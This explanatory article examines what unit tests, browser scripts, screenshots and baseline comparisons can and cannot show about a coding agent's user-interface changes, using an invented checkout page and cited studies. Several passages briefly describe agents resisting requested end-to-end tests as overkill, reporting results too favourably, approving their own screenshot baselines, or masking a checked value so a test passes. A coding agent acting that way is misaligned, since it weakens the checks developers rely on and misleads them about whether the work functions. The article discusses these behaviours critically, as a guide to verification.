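# Screenshots and browser runs as evidence for coding agents' user-interface changes

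## User-interface changes and the evidence an agent can offer

A user-interface change is an edit to software that alters what people see or can do on a screen, such as adding a button or moving a menu. A coding agent is a language model that edits code, runs commands and reports on its own work. After making a user-interface change, the agent usually writes a short message claiming that the change works, which it can support with test results, screenshots or a record of a browser session.

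These kinds of evidence support different claims because the agent writes code, while people use the page the browser renders from markup, styles, scripts, fonts and data. A developer's post, *Your coding agent should watch its own work run*, attributes a class of failures to this difference, since passing tests, clean type checks and a successful build provide evidence only about the code. The post offers one practitioner's experience and no failure rates, but the difference between code and the rendered page follows from how browsers work.

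### From source code to pixels

The browser first parses the HTML, the page's markup, into the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of all the page's elements, visible or not, that scripts can read and alter. Kosaka notes in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*, an account of how Chrome works, that feeding HTML to a browser never produces an error. If a developer closes a bold tag before the italic tag inside it, the browser rearranges the tags into a valid tree. An agent that misplaces a tag may therefore get no error, just a tree with a different structure from the one its source file suggests. Frameworks that compile their own markup are often stricter. By default, the browser stops parsing to run each script it reaches, so scripts can also make the DOM differ from the HTML file before anything appears on screen.

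Next the browser works out a style for every element, using the page's CSS rules and its own default stylesheet. A rule that matches no element has no effect and raises no error. If an agent misspells a button's class name, the code still looks fine, but the button keeps its default look.

Layout then gives each element a position and a size. The browser builds a second tree for this, and its contents differ from the DOM's. It leaves out elements with the style `display: none`, which remain in the DOM, and includes text that a stylesheet adds before a paragraph, which the DOM lacks. Positions also depend on one another. Font size affects where lines break, line breaks set a paragraph's height, and that height moves whatever comes below. A longer label can therefore push a control elsewhere on the page out of position, perhaps only on narrow screens, and a reader can't tell this from the edited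 line of code.

Painting determines which elements appear on top of others. An element can have the right size, position and colours but still be hidden under another, like a dialog box that opens behind its own backdrop. Finally, the browser turns the page into pixels in separate layers and combines them into a frame, a step called compositing. When someone scrolls, the browser can move the existing layers and combine them again without repeating the layout.

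The browser repeats these steps many times. According to *Understand the critical path*, a lesson on web.dev, Google's teaching site for web developers, it typically draws a first version of the page without waiting for fonts or images, then reruns some or all of the steps as those files arrive. If the page has reserved no space for a late image, the content around it can jump. Chromium's *The Rendering Critical Path* describes how the page keeps changing after it loads, in response to user input and to scripts that alter the DOM. web.dev's *Rendering performance* accordingly lists JavaScript first in the cycle, before style, layout, paint and compositing.

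Those scripts can fail without changing how the page looks. In many modern frameworks, the server sends finished markup and a script then attaches the behaviour to it, a step known as hydration. When hydration fails silently, the page looks fine but does nothing. *Your coding agent should watch its own work run* lists this as a common fault, along with a form whose handler reads a field someone recently renamed, a server that answers in an outdated format, and a component that passes its tests although no page loads it. In each case, every piece of code can look correct on its own. web.dev's *Three common types of test automation* illustrates the problem with a cupboard whose two drawers each slide well alone but block each other.

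### A checkout page with two defects

In an invented example of such faults, a shop asks a coding agent to add a discount-code field and an Apply button at the very bottom of its checkout page. The agent adds both, but on a phone 390 pixels wide, a bar fixed to the bottom of the screen covers the button, and the shopper cannot scroll it into view. The discount also disappears when the shopper reloads the page.

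The button is covered because of how the browser lays out and paints the page. Etemad and Atkins explain in *CSS Positioned Layout Module Level 3*, the working draft of the relevant web standard, that the browser by default arranges boxes so that none overlap. A box with the style `position: fixed` is left out of that arrangement. It doesn't affect the size or position of its neighbours, it can lie over them, and it stays in place on the screen while the rest of the page scrolls. Suppose the bar is 80 pixels tall and the button occupies the last 60 pixels of the page. When the shopper scrolls to the end, the button is in the bottom 60 pixels of the screen, behind the bar, and this can happen even if the code for both is correct.

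The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's accessibility guidelines, warns about this fault for people who move through a page by keyboard. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.4.11 Focus Not Obscured (Minimum) (Level AA)* lists sticky footers, sticky headers and non-modal dialogs as the typical content that hides the control in use, and W3C's *Focus Not Obscured (Enhanced)* lists a footer that hides even part of that control as a common mistake. One remedy in the guidance is scroll padding, a style setting that makes the browser stop scrolling with the control clear of the bar. This setting alone is not enough for the last control on a page, because the browser cannot scroll past the end of the document. The page also needs empty space below that control, at least as tall as the bar.

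The discount vanishes because of where the page keeps its data. A reload discards the DOM and everything the page's scripts held in memory, and the browser rebuilds the page from what the server sends and what the browser has stored. A lower total that existed only in the open page is therefore lost.

### Four claims inside "it works"

An agent that reports "the discount field works" may mean any of four things:

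- The code runs. It builds and starts, and its functions return the right values without crashing.
- The page looks right. The elements that should be visible are visible, in the right place and legible, at the screen sizes that matter.
- A user can complete the action. Someone with an ordinary device can find the control, operate it and get the result.
- The result persists. It is still there after a reload and, where it should be, on another device or in the shop's records.

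None of the four guarantees the next. Hydration failures produce pages that look right but don't respond to the user. In the checkout example, the code can calculate every discount correctly even though a shopper on a phone can't tap Apply. On a desktop computer, where the bar doesn't cover the button, a shopper can enter a code and see the total fall, but still lose the discount on reload. So the answer to "does it work?" depends on the claim and on the conditions, which include at least the screen width, the browser and the data behind the page.

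Deciding whether an interface "looks right" also takes judgement. A missing or covered button is a fault by almost any standard, but a cramped or ugly form may match the request exactly. *Your coding agent should watch its own work run* leaves judgements of quality to the human, because a browser can show that a page renders and a form submits, but not whether the page is any good.

### What an agent can put forward

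web.dev's *Types of automated testing* warns that the names of tests have no rigorous definitions and shift from one codebase to the next, so the main terms need fixing.

A unit test runs one function or component in isolation with known inputs and compares the output with the expected answer. It usually runs without a browser or in a simulated one. The comparison is called an assertion, which is a condition the test checks, such as "the total is 45" or "this button is visible". Unless the code crashes, a test fails only when one of its assertions is false.

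A headless browser is a browser engine running without a visible window, which makes it convenient for an agent working on a server. According to Kvitek's *Chrome Headless mode*, Chrome's headless mode used to be a separate implementation that shared none of the ordinary browser's code. Chrome has since unified the two modes, but the old version is still available as a program named `chrome-headless-shell`, so "I checked it in headless Chrome" can refer to either.

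A browser script, or end-to-end test, opens the running application in a browser, with or without a visible window. It then clicks and types as a user would and checks assertions about the outcome. Playwright is a library for writing such scripts. Its *Writing tests* explains that every test starts in the equivalent of a new browser profile, so nothing carries over from an earlier test.

A screenshot is an image of the rendered page at one moment and one size of the viewport, the visible area of the browser window. A single headless Chrome command can save one at, for example, 412 by 892 pixels.

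An accessibility snapshot is a text outline of a page. Browsers derive an accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive technology. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists a name, a description, a role (such as button, link or heading) and a state (such as ticked or collapsed) for each entry. The snapshot shows much of this information in lines such as `checkbox "Toggle Todo"`. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, Playwright's command-line tool produces a new snapshot after every command. The snapshot includes the positions of elements on the screen only if the agent asks for them.

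A screenshot or accessibility snapshot is a record of the interface, and it passes or fails only when compared with an expectation. A test can do this by comparing the new record with a stored one. Playwright's *Snapshot testing* recommends such comparisons for catching unintended changes across a whole page, and separate assertions for checking precise conditions. It also warns that developers may approve a changed snapshot without understanding the change, which can hide a bug. When an agent judges a screenshot by looking at it, the model makes the comparison itself, and models misread images.

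### Observation, inference and the agent's several jobs

Playwright's introductory example opens the library's website, clicks the "Get started" link and checks that a heading named "Installation" is visible. If the test passes, we have observed that the heading became visible after the click on that run, in a clean profile and at that window size. We can reasonably infer that visitors can find the installation instructions, but only by assuming that their browsers and screens resemble the test's in the ways that matter. Screenshots need the same care. Headless Chrome has a timeout option that captures the page after a set number of milliseconds even if it is still loading, so an image missing from the screenshot may mean that the page is broken or that the image hadn't loaded yet.

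*Verify the result*, a lesson for developers who work with agents, treats the agent's closing summary as a list of claims and pairs each with suitable evidence. A rule about what a form accepts calls for tests at the boundaries, such as an empty name and one of 51 characters. Checking that an error message is clear and visible requires opening the page at a couple of sizes. The lesson's model report also lists what nobody verified, which in its example is how the error message appears in the browser. Listing this keeps the reader from taking an observation about the server as evidence about the page.

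A coding agent usually writes the code, picks the check, reads the result and reports it. *Your coding agent should watch its own work run* calls the agent "the only witness to its own work" and describes a developer who wanted end-to-end tests for a tool. The agent advised against them as overkill, citing the setup effort. The developer insisted, and three minutes later had tests for the tool's critical paths. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that evidence may be missing because the agent decided against collecting it.

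The developer usually checks the screenshots directly instead of relying on the agent's summary. This guards against the agent misreading a screenshot or describing the result too favorably. It helps less if the agent misunderstood the task earlier, which a second look by the same model may or may not catch. For example, an agent that misreads a 50-character limit as 500 can write the wrong limit into both the form and the test, and the test will pass.

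## Why passing unit tests say little about the rendered page

Many unit tests of user-interface code are component tests. A component is a reusable piece of a page, such as a discount form. The test builds the component, fills in a field or presses a button, and checks what changed. Launching a browser takes time, so many projects run these tests in Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser, with a library that imitates the parts of a browser the component needs.

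Unit tests for user interfaces often run in jsdom, which aims, according to its documentation, to emulate enough of a web browser to be useful for testing and for extracting data from websites. It parses HTML into a DOM as a browser does, and a component's code can then add elements, change text and respond to clicks, but jsdom doesn't lay out or paint the page.

### A DOM without a layout

The jsdom documentation lists layout as a major feature outside the project's scope. Code that reads an element's position or size usually gets zero. For example, `offsetTop`, which in a browser gives an element's distance from the top of its container, is 0 for both a heading and a footer far below it. A user reported on jsdom's issue tracker that a page's height still read 0 after they set it to 1,234. The reply was that real heights would require a layout system, which the project had no plans to build.

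jsdom's `pretendToBeVisual` option marks the document as visible and turns on a timing function that animations use, but jsdom still draws nothing.

The zeros make tests of position useless. When the checkout page from the previous section is scrolled to the end on a phone screen 844 pixels tall, the fixed bar starts 764 pixels down and covers the Apply button, which ends at 844. An assertion that the button ends at or above the top of the bar would correctly fail in a real browser. In jsdom both positions are 0, so the assertion passes. If the assertion requires a gap of at least one pixel, it always fails in jsdom, even after the agent has fixed the problem.

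A test can overwrite the zeros with made-up measurements, and the documentation explains how. This is useful for testing code that reacts to sizes, such as a menu that opens upwards when there is little room below it. But whoever writes the test chooses the measurements, so an agent that believes the button doesn't overlap the bar will supply measurements that match that belief.

### Missing styles, mocked servers and saved markup

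By default, jsdom doesn't load external stylesheets, scripts or images. A setting turns this on, but a project's test configuration may still replace stylesheets with empty files. Without the stylesheet, an element that should be hidden counts as visible, and a misspelled class name makes no difference to the element's style. Loading the stylesheet lets a test check that an element has `display: none`, but not where `position: fixed` places an element, because jsdom doesn't compute layout.

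Component tests usually replace the server too, with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared answer. jsdom's `requestInterceptor()` helper does this for network requests, so they never leave the test. Mocks keep tests fast and make rare events, such as an expired discount code or a server error, easy to produce. But the agent writes the prepared answer from its own idea of what the server sends. If the real server sends the new price as `newTotal` and the agent uses `total` in both the component and the mock, the test passes but the live page shows no price.

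Some projects also save a component's markup as text and compare it with the markup from later runs. Such a snapshot of the checkout page might contain `class="pay-bar"`, but not the stylesheet's rules for that class. If someone edited those rules to change the bar from an ordinary block to a fixed one that covered the button, the snapshot would still match. Adding a wrapper element with no visible effect would make the comparison fail. The first snapshot is even weaker evidence because there is nothing to compare it with, so an agent that saves it just after a faulty edit records the fault as the expected result.

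### A passing test for the broken checkout page

The test below covers the discount form. `renderCheckout` is the agent's own function for building the page, and `waitFor` repeats a check until it succeeds or time runs out.

```js
test("SAVE10 lowers the total to 45", async () => {
  const applyCode = async () => ({ total: 45 });            // 1
  renderCheckout(document.body, { total: 50, applyCode });  // 2
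  const button = document.querySelector("#apply");          // 3
  expect(button).not.toBeNull();                            // 4
  document.querySelector("#code").value = "SAVE10";         // 5
  button.click();                                           // 6
  await waitFor(() => expect(                               // 7
    document.querySelector("#total").textContent).toBe("45.00"));
});
```

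The checkout page has two defects that cannot make this test fail. The bar covers the button on a phone, and the discount disappears when the page reloads.

- Line 1 replaces the shop's server with a function that always answers 45. It stores nothing. It also ignores the code it receives, so the test would pass even if the form sent an empty one.
- Line 2 builds the page in jsdom. If the bar belongs to a site-wide template, it isn't there at all. If it belongs to the checkout page, it is an element without a size or position.
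- Lines 3 and 4 find the button in the DOM, which contains covered buttons as well as visible ones.
- Line 5 puts the code straight into the field, so nobody has to see the field or reach it.
- Line 6 sends a click directly to the button. A shopper's tap goes to a point on the screen, and the browser gives it to whatever is on top there, which on the phone is the bar. Calling `click()` would bypass the bar in a real browser too.
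- Line 7 reads the total from the same DOM a moment later, and the test ends. The discount disappears only on reload, which is a form of navigation, so jsdom can't perform one.

A developer who thought to test a reload could partly imitate one. If the page is supposed to keep the discount in the browser's storage, which jsdom provides, the test could build the page a second time and check the total again. If the shop's server is supposed to keep it, the mock would have to store the discount, and the test wouldn't check whether the real server does.

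The test does show that when someone presses Apply, the form calls its discount function and displays the result with two decimal places. If the agent had forgotten to connect the button, line 7 would fail.

### The same mistake in code and test

The tests described so far were correct but did not check for the defects. A test can also contain the same mistake as the code, as when the misread 50-character limit in the previous section went into both the form and its test.

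Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often tests detect faults when a model has already written the faulty code. They had five models solve Python programming tasks and kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. After dropping the faults that were easiest to detect, they asked the same models for tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code, as in a typical coding session, or in a new conversation with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests written in the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%.

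The tests in both set-ups executed roughly 95 to 99% of the lines of code on average, so a coverage report would have shown almost no difference between them. In a separate comparison, models given both the description and the code did only slightly better than models given the code alone, which suggests that they mostly followed the code. Asking them to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, didn't make up for having seen the code.

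Real bugs show the same pattern. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for buggy and repaired versions of methods from open-source Java projects. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one. One method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal whenever their characters matched, even if the program stored them as different types. The buggy version treated them as unequal, and a model that saw it wrote a test requiring that result. Across the study, models that saw buggy code wrote more misguided tests and fewer that caught the bug. Even so, most of the tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the repaired code, so they missed the bug, as the checkout test above did.

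Zhao and colleagues got better tests by having the model describe what the method was meant to do, then generate tests from that description with the code removed. Adding the description while leaving the code in view wasn't enough. Removing the code helps when the test would otherwise copy a mistake from it, but it can't help when the agent misread the request, as with the character limit. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) finds that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

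The weak point of tests written by models seems to be the expected answers. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' solutions to programming problems scored up to 40% higher on the models' own tests than on the official ones. When the models wrote only the test inputs and the expected answers came from a correct solution, the scores were at most 5% higher.

None of these experiments used interface code, so the percentages don't apply to it. But I expect the problem to be at least as bad for layout.

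When an agent writes both the page and its test, the usual mistake is an omission. An agent that didn't think of a fixed bar while writing the page has little reason to think of it while writing the test.

### Bugs that people reported with pictures

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) was built to measure how well agents handle software that people look at. Its 619 tasks come from 17 JavaScript libraries for work such as interface design, diagrams and maps. Each task is based on a real bug report or feature request, with a picture or video in the report or its tests. The agent has to change the library's code, and the benchmark grades the change by running the project's own tests. At least one of those tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The best agent solved 12.2% of the tasks.

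When a task's report included a picture, human reviewers judged the picture necessary in 83.5% of cases. In a smaller development set, one agent solved 17.6% of such tasks with the pictures and 8.8% without them. Giving agents a browser and a screenshot tool made little difference to their overall scores.

For 69 of the benchmark's 619 tasks, the tests compared screenshots pixel by pixel, which Yang and colleagues say reveals differences that functional unit tests cannot detect. The other 550 were graded in other ways, so developers can evidently write ordinary tests for many bugs that people report with pictures. These counts don't measure how often tests detect such bugs, because a bug could enter the benchmark only if its fix came with a working test, and the people who wrote those tests already knew what the bug was.

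OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark tests the running application. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, it contained over 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. Some were management tasks, where the model chose between proposals. The coding tasks were graded with end-to-end tests that experienced engineers had checked three times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, passed 26.2% of them. The score doesn't show how many of the failed solutions would have passed unit tests, so it doesn't measure how much unit tests miss.

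Scores on SWE-bench Multimodal have since tripled. *VisualRepair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system solved 196 of the 517 tasks in the main test set, or 37.9%, the best result as of March 2026. It solved 77 of 79 tasks from OpenLayers, a mapping library, but only 28 of 133 from Carbon, a set of interface components and the library closest to everyday page work. Without OpenLayers, the overall figure is 27%. The models named in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

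*A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower repair rate, with even the best agents fixing only "the low tens of percent" of defects that show only on screen. That estimate is based on the original SWE-bench Multimodal results and a benchmark of iPhone apps where the best agent reached 12%, so the VisualRepair figure is more recent for web libraries. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field mostly report their own results on benchmarks they built.

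These scores all measure whether agents can repair visual bugs, not whether tests detect them. The survey addresses detection more directly by naming visual appearance as the blind spot of grading code by compiling it and running tests. The better repair systems therefore render the page again after a change. VisualRepair first discards changes that don't compile. If it can reproduce the bug on a page, it then takes a screenshot of each remaining attempt and discards any that looks identical to the original bug, since code can compile without changing how the page looks.

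### What unit tests do support

Unit tests are still the quickest evidence for an agent to collect. They don't start a browser or wait for a server, so an agent can run hundreds after every edit. With fixed inputs, they should also give the same result each time, although this takes some care. Yang and colleagues ran the tests for each of 679 candidate tasks ten times and removed the tasks with inconsistent results, which left 643.

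A failed unit test also narrows the search for the fault. If the discount function returns 40 for a basket of 50 and a 10% code, the fault is in that function or something it calls. A wrong total in a screenshot could come from the server, the script, the formatting or old data. Many interface bugs are logic errors of this kind. *RepoRepair* (2026) finds that code-logic issues outnumber purely visual ones even in SWE-bench Multimodal. *Coding Triangle* also found that tests a model writes for its own code catch some of its errors.

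Tools such as Vitest and Playwright can run component tests in a real browser instead of jsdom. Elements there have real sizes and positions, so the overlap assertion from earlier can fail because of an actual overlap. The test still has to load the shop's stylesheet, use a phone-sized viewport, scroll to the end and include the bar, since nothing would cover the discount form without it.

Unit tests for the checkout page can show that the discount function returns the right totals, provided the expected totals come from the shop's rules and not from the source code. They can also show that an expired discount code produces the right error text, that the Apply button is in the DOM and is disabled during a request, and that pressing it sends one request with the right discount code. Someone has to render the page to find out whether a shopper on a phone can read that error or press that button.

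## What a screenshot shows and what it leaves out

A screenshot is the quickest way to see the rendered page, but it records only one state, at one moment, in one browser, at one viewport size and with one set of data. A screenshot of a checkout page might show an empty discount field, half a second after loading, in Chrome on Linux, at 1280 by 720 pixels, with a basket worth 50. The same code can produce a different image if any of these conditions changes, and the agent often leaves most of them at the capture tool's defaults.

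### Opening the right page

To take a screenshot, the agent first has to open the page, usually from a copy of the site running on its own machine. The sample test configuration from Frontend Checklist, an advice site for web developers, uses port 3000 and a setting called `reuseExistingServer`, which makes the test tool use any server already running on that port instead of starting a new one. This saves time, but if that server is still running an earlier build, the screenshot shows the old page. The agent may then keep fixing a bug that no longer exists, or report that a page is fine after breaking it. It can guard against this by checking for something only the new build contains, such as a version number.

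The agent can also end up on the wrong page. Playwright's `page.goto` follows redirects and doesn't raise an error if the server returns a 404 "Not Found" or 500 "Internal Server Error". Many shops redirect visitors from the checkout to the basket page if their basket is empty, and it usually is in a Playwright test, which starts with a clean browser profile. The basket page also has a total and some buttons, so a screenshot of it can be mistaken for the checkout. A test can check the address with `toHaveURL` from Playwright's *PageAssertions*. If the site shows errors without changing the address, the test also needs to check the page's content.

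### Loading, fonts and animation

By default, Playwright's `page.goto` waits for the browser's load event, which fires after the stylesheets and most of the images in the markup have loaded. Scripts often request more data after that, so a screenshot taken then may show a loading spinner or a total of 0. Playwright can also wait until there has been no network activity for half a second, but its documentation discourages this in tests and recommends assertions about the page instead. For the checkout page, the agent could wait until the total is 50.

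Fonts can load late too, and in the meantime a wider substitute font can push a button's label onto a second line. Vitest's *Visual Regression Testing*, a guide to screenshot tests, suggests waiting for the browser to report that its fonts are ready. Waiting doesn't help when the developer's computer has a font installed that the site never sends to visitors, so the screenshot looks right only on that computer.

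Playwright's ordinary screenshot command leaves animations running, so a menu that takes 300 milliseconds to slide open may appear half open. Its comparison command, `toHaveScreenshot`, fast-forwards finite animations to their end and resets endless ones to their starting position. This makes the images repeatable, but it can remove something a user would see. If an error message fades out after three seconds, fast-forwarding removes it before the capture.

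### Pixel density and simulated phones

Web pages measure lengths in CSS pixels, and a phone may use several physical pixels for each one. The iPhone 15 profile in Playwright has a viewport of 393 by 852 CSS pixels and a density of 3, so an ordinary screenshot is 1,179 by 2,556 pixels. On a desktop monitor, 12-pixel text in that screenshot can appear at three times its nominal size, so a reviewer may not realise how small it is on the phone. `toHaveScreenshot` saves one image pixel per CSS pixel by default, which keeps the file small but loses fine detail.

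A page can look different in a narrow desktop browser window than on a phone. Phone browsers use a line in the markup called the viewport meta tag, which normally sets the page's layout width to the width of the screen. Without it, they lay the page out at desktop width and shrink the result, often until the text is too small to read. Playwright takes the tag into account only when its `isMobile` option is on. If an agent sets the width to 390 pixels and leaves `isMobile` off, a page without the tag can look well arranged in the screenshot but be too small to read on a real phone.

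The phone profiles in Playwright turn this option on, but they still run desktop browser engines. According to a testing guide from Hyperping, a company that sells website monitoring, the iPhone 15 profile uses the desktop version of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, so it still differs from Safari on an actual iPhone.

### Full-page capture and fixed elements

An ordinary screenshot includes only the viewport. Playwright's *Screenshots* says the full-page option works "as if you had a very tall screen" that fits the whole page. Fixed elements make full-page screenshots hard to interpret because the position of those elements depends on the screen's height.

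Suppose the checkout page is 1,900 pixels tall on the phone. On a screen that tall, the fixed bar would fill the last 80 pixels of the page and cover the Apply button, so the image would show the fault. A tool that extends the picture without moving the bar would leave it 764 pixels from the top, over another part of the page, and the button would look uncovered. Some tools scroll and join several pictures, which can repeat the bar in each strip.

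A full-page screenshot can show a page in a form that visitors never see. It can contain blank boxes where the site loads images only as the visitor scrolls towards them, and a banner designed to fill the screen may stretch to the height of the page. To check a fixed element, an agent should scroll to the relevant position and take an ordinary viewport screenshot.

### The checkout page on a desktop and a phone

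On a desktop, the agent can scroll to the end of the checkout page, enter SAVE10, press Apply and take a screenshot. The screenshot shows the field, the button and a total of 45, with nothing covering them. This is good evidence that the page looks right at that size and in that state.

A phone screenshot taken when the page opens shows the top of the page and the fixed bar, but not the discount form further down. A screenshot taken after the agent scrolls to the end shows the bar across the bottom and no Apply button. The missing button is the only sign of the fault, so someone who doesn't know the page should have one sees an ordinary checkout page. Models also make mistakes when they read such screenshots.

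Neither screenshot alone shows that the discount disappears on reload. Before the reload, the total is correctly 45. Afterwards it is 50 and the code field is empty, as on a page where nobody has entered a code. To catch the fault, the agent would have to apply the code, take a screenshot, reload the page, take another and compare the two. Even if the second screenshot still showed 45, the page might have read the discount from the browser's storage, and the shop's server might have no record of it.

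### How often one environment misleads

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Render Everywhere?*, measured how often a generated page that renders in one environment fails in another. They had eight AI set-ups recreate each of 60 existing web pages from a picture. The set-ups included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the coding tools Cursor and v0, and a research system called DCGen. The researchers kept 254 of the 480 resulting pages for comparison and dropped the rest, which were blank or malformed, failed during capture, or depended on interactive features such as collapsible menus.

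They rendered each remaining page in nine environments, six on desktop computers and three on phones. They compared the Chrome on Windows version with each of the other eight, making 2,032 comparisons in total. Two people with experience in web development labelled every pair. A phone page counted as compatible if it rearranged its content sensibly, but not if elements were missing, overlapping or cut off.

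The main analysis covered 203 pages, and 139 of them (68%) failed in at least one environment. Nearly all the failures appeared only when the device changed. Just 1% of the pages failed only because of a change of desktop browser. These results suggest that an agent with time for two screenshots would catch more failures by using one desktop and one phone than by using two desktop browsers.

The most common symptom, in 42% of the incompatible pairs, was a page that shrank to fit the phone until its text was too small to read. Among the 139 failing pages, 46% had a missing or misused viewport meta tag, which a narrow desktop window can hide. Another 29.5% used flexible layouts but didn't let the items wrap onto a new line. Almost all the pages contained code meant to adapt them to different screens, so finding such code is weak evidence that it works.

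Scores for resemblance to the original picture didn't predict these failures well. DCGen with GPT-4 scored among the best at matching the text and position of individual elements, yet 84% of its pages had at least one failure. Failure rates also varied widely between set-ups. All 43 pages from GPT-5.1 under direct prompting failed, compared with 5 of 19 from v0.

For comparison, 24 of 60 pages written by people (40%) failed. The two groups weren't fully matched, because the generated pages drew on two families of source pages and the human pages came from only one of them. The prompts also didn't ask for pages that work on phones. A coding agent editing an existing site often inherits a viewport tag from the template, so 68% probably overstates the failure rate for that kind of work. Still, the study shows that a good desktop screenshot is weak evidence that a page works on phones.

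### Comparing a screenshot with a baseline image

A team that wants to detect changes without looking at every picture can store an approved screenshot, called a baseline image, and compare later ones with it. Playwright's `toHaveScreenshot` first captures the page repeatedly until two pictures in a row are the same. It then compares the last one with the baseline, pixel by pixel. A colour threshold determines how different two pixels must be to count as changed. The test divides the number of changed pixels by the total and fails if the result exceeds the tolerance:

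changed pixels ÷ all pixels ≤ tolerance

The sample settings in Vitest's guide include a viewport of 1280 by 720 and a tolerance of 1%. An image of that size has 921,600 pixels, so up to 9,216 can change before the test fails. A button 80 pixels wide and 32 tall covers 2,560 pixels, so the test would still pass if three such buttons vanished and nothing else moved.

A percentage tolerance hides larger changes in larger images. A full-page capture 3,600 pixels tall has five times as many pixels, so the same 1% tolerance allows 46,080 to change, enough for 18 missing buttons. If the test captures only the discount form, at 400 by 120 pixels, the tolerance allows just 480 pixels to change. The missing button is 5.3% of that image, so the test fails. Vitest therefore recommends capturing specific components unless the aim is to test the whole page.

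In a test logged in *Local visual regression testing*, Ricciuti (2026) had Claude change a page's accent colour to orange, then ran Playwright's comparison without setting a tolerance. The test failed with 6,216 changed pixels. If the image was 1280 by 720, that is 0.67% of its pixels, so the test would have passed with a 1% tolerance, despite a colour change across the page.

Teams can also mask parts of the page that change often, such as the time. Playwright covers each masked element with a pink box in the image, so the comparison ignores whatever is underneath. If an agent masks the order total to stop a test from failing, the test can no longer detect a wrong total.

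### Harmless differences that fail the test

Setting the tolerance to zero would catch the missing button but also make the test fail for trivial reasons. According to Vitest, the main one is font rendering, which differs between Windows, macOS and Linux. Graphics hardware, browser versions and headless mode can also change the image.

Suppose a page has 1,500 characters of text, and rendering it on a different operating system changes ten pixels in each character by more than the colour threshold. That is 15,000 pixels, or 1.6% of a 1280 by 720 image. A reader wouldn't notice, yet the test fails at the same 1% tolerance that lets the missing button through. Any tolerance strict enough to catch the missing button would also fail this harmless change, which is about six times as large. A new line of text at the top of the page can also move everything below it, which changes thousands of pixels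 without breaking anything.

Vitest's suggestions for text-heavy areas include raising the tolerance to 10%. Applied to a whole 1280 by 720 page, that would allow 92,160 pixels to change, the area of 36 buttons. It is better to take both pictures in the same environment, such as a container, which packages the same browser and fonts for every machine. Vitest also recommends this, and it puts the browser and operating system in each baseline's file name to keep pictures from different environments separate.

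### Why a baseline shows sameness

A passing comparison shows only that the page still looks roughly as it did when someone saved the baseline, and the page may have been wrong then. On the first run there is no baseline, so Vitest saves the current screenshot and fails the test with a message to review the image. If an agent adds the discount form, saves the phone screenshot as the baseline without noticing the missing button and runs the test again, the test passes. It will keep passing until somebody moves the bar to fix the page, and that repair may make it fail.

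A new feature is supposed to change the page, so the agent should expect the comparison with the old baseline to fail. Somebody then has to decide whether the new screenshot is correct. An agent that runs the command to update the baseline makes that decision itself, whether or not it has looked at the image.

Baseline screenshots are more useful for parts of the interface that nobody meant to change. Ricciuti describes a developer who makes a login button bold, unaware that another page uses the same button style. A baseline for the other page would reveal the change, provided the tolerance is strict enough. Sentry, which sells a screenshot comparison service, blocks a code change until someone approves the visual differences. In an example from Sentry's *Catch visual regressions with Snapshots, now in beta*, 52 screenshots were modified and 338 were unchanged, so a reviewer can skip the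 338 but still has to decide on the 52. Sentry also concedes that producing good screenshots can take more effort than it is worth.

### Using a model to compare pictures

Pixel counts work poorly for comparing browsers, because small differences in text and scrollbars are normal. In *XBIDetective*, Grewal, Graham and colleagues (2025) instead tried using a vision-capable model to find sites that render differently in Firefox and Chrome, since such differences can point to browser bugs. Their team included developers at Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

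The researchers started with 1,052 websites from reports of compatibility problems. They took five screenshots of each site in each browser, one second apart, and overlaid them so that moving parts such as picture carousels appeared as a blend. One researcher then checked the results by hand. The two browsers differed on 243 sites and matched on 538, probably because developers had already fixed many of the reported problems. The other 271 sites, about a quarter, gave unusable screenshots, sometimes because the site had blocked the automated browser.

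The model first identified advertisements and changing elements to ignore, then looked for other differences and rated their severity. The best version, a specially trained Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right for 79% of sites, compared with about 69% for always answering "no difference". Its recall, the share of sites in a severity category that it placed there, averaged 59% across categories. It reported no difference on 106 sites that had one, often missing pop-ups, font differences or images that had failed to load. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now an old model, so current models may do better.

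Grewal and colleagues then ran the tool on 1,695 sites without first sorting the screenshots by hand. It reported 78 differences, but nobody established the correct answers, so its error rate on this set is unknown. Pop-ups that appeared in only one browser caused false alarms, as did a login page that showed a new background image on each visit. When the researchers compared two versions of Firefox, they got 998 usable pairs of screenshots, against 818 for Firefox and Chrome, and saw fewer errors.

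Guo and colleagues tested whether screenshots help a model that also has a text record of the rendered page. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the names of two environments and the DOM from each, then asked whether the page was compatible. In a second condition, the models also received both screenshots. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision (the share of reported failures that are real).

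Adding the screenshots lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.851 to 0.779 and Opus 4.8's from 0.856 to 0.728. With them, GPT-5.5 found 89% of the failures instead of 81%, but its precision fell from 90% to 69%. Opus 4.8 got worse on both measures. Guo and colleagues suggest that harmless visual differences distracted the models from clearer signals in the DOM, but they didn't test this.

The researchers' own detector, XCompat, scored 0.903 on the same 408 pairs without using a language model. It applies fixed rules to the DOM and the screenshots to check, for example, whether the content is wider than the screen or an image's proportions have changed. The researchers designed those rules around faults they had found in pages from the same eight set-ups, which gave XCompat an advantage over the general models. But a program can measure whether a page is too wide for a phone, and for faults of that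 kind the measurement is better evidence than a model's assessment of the screenshot.

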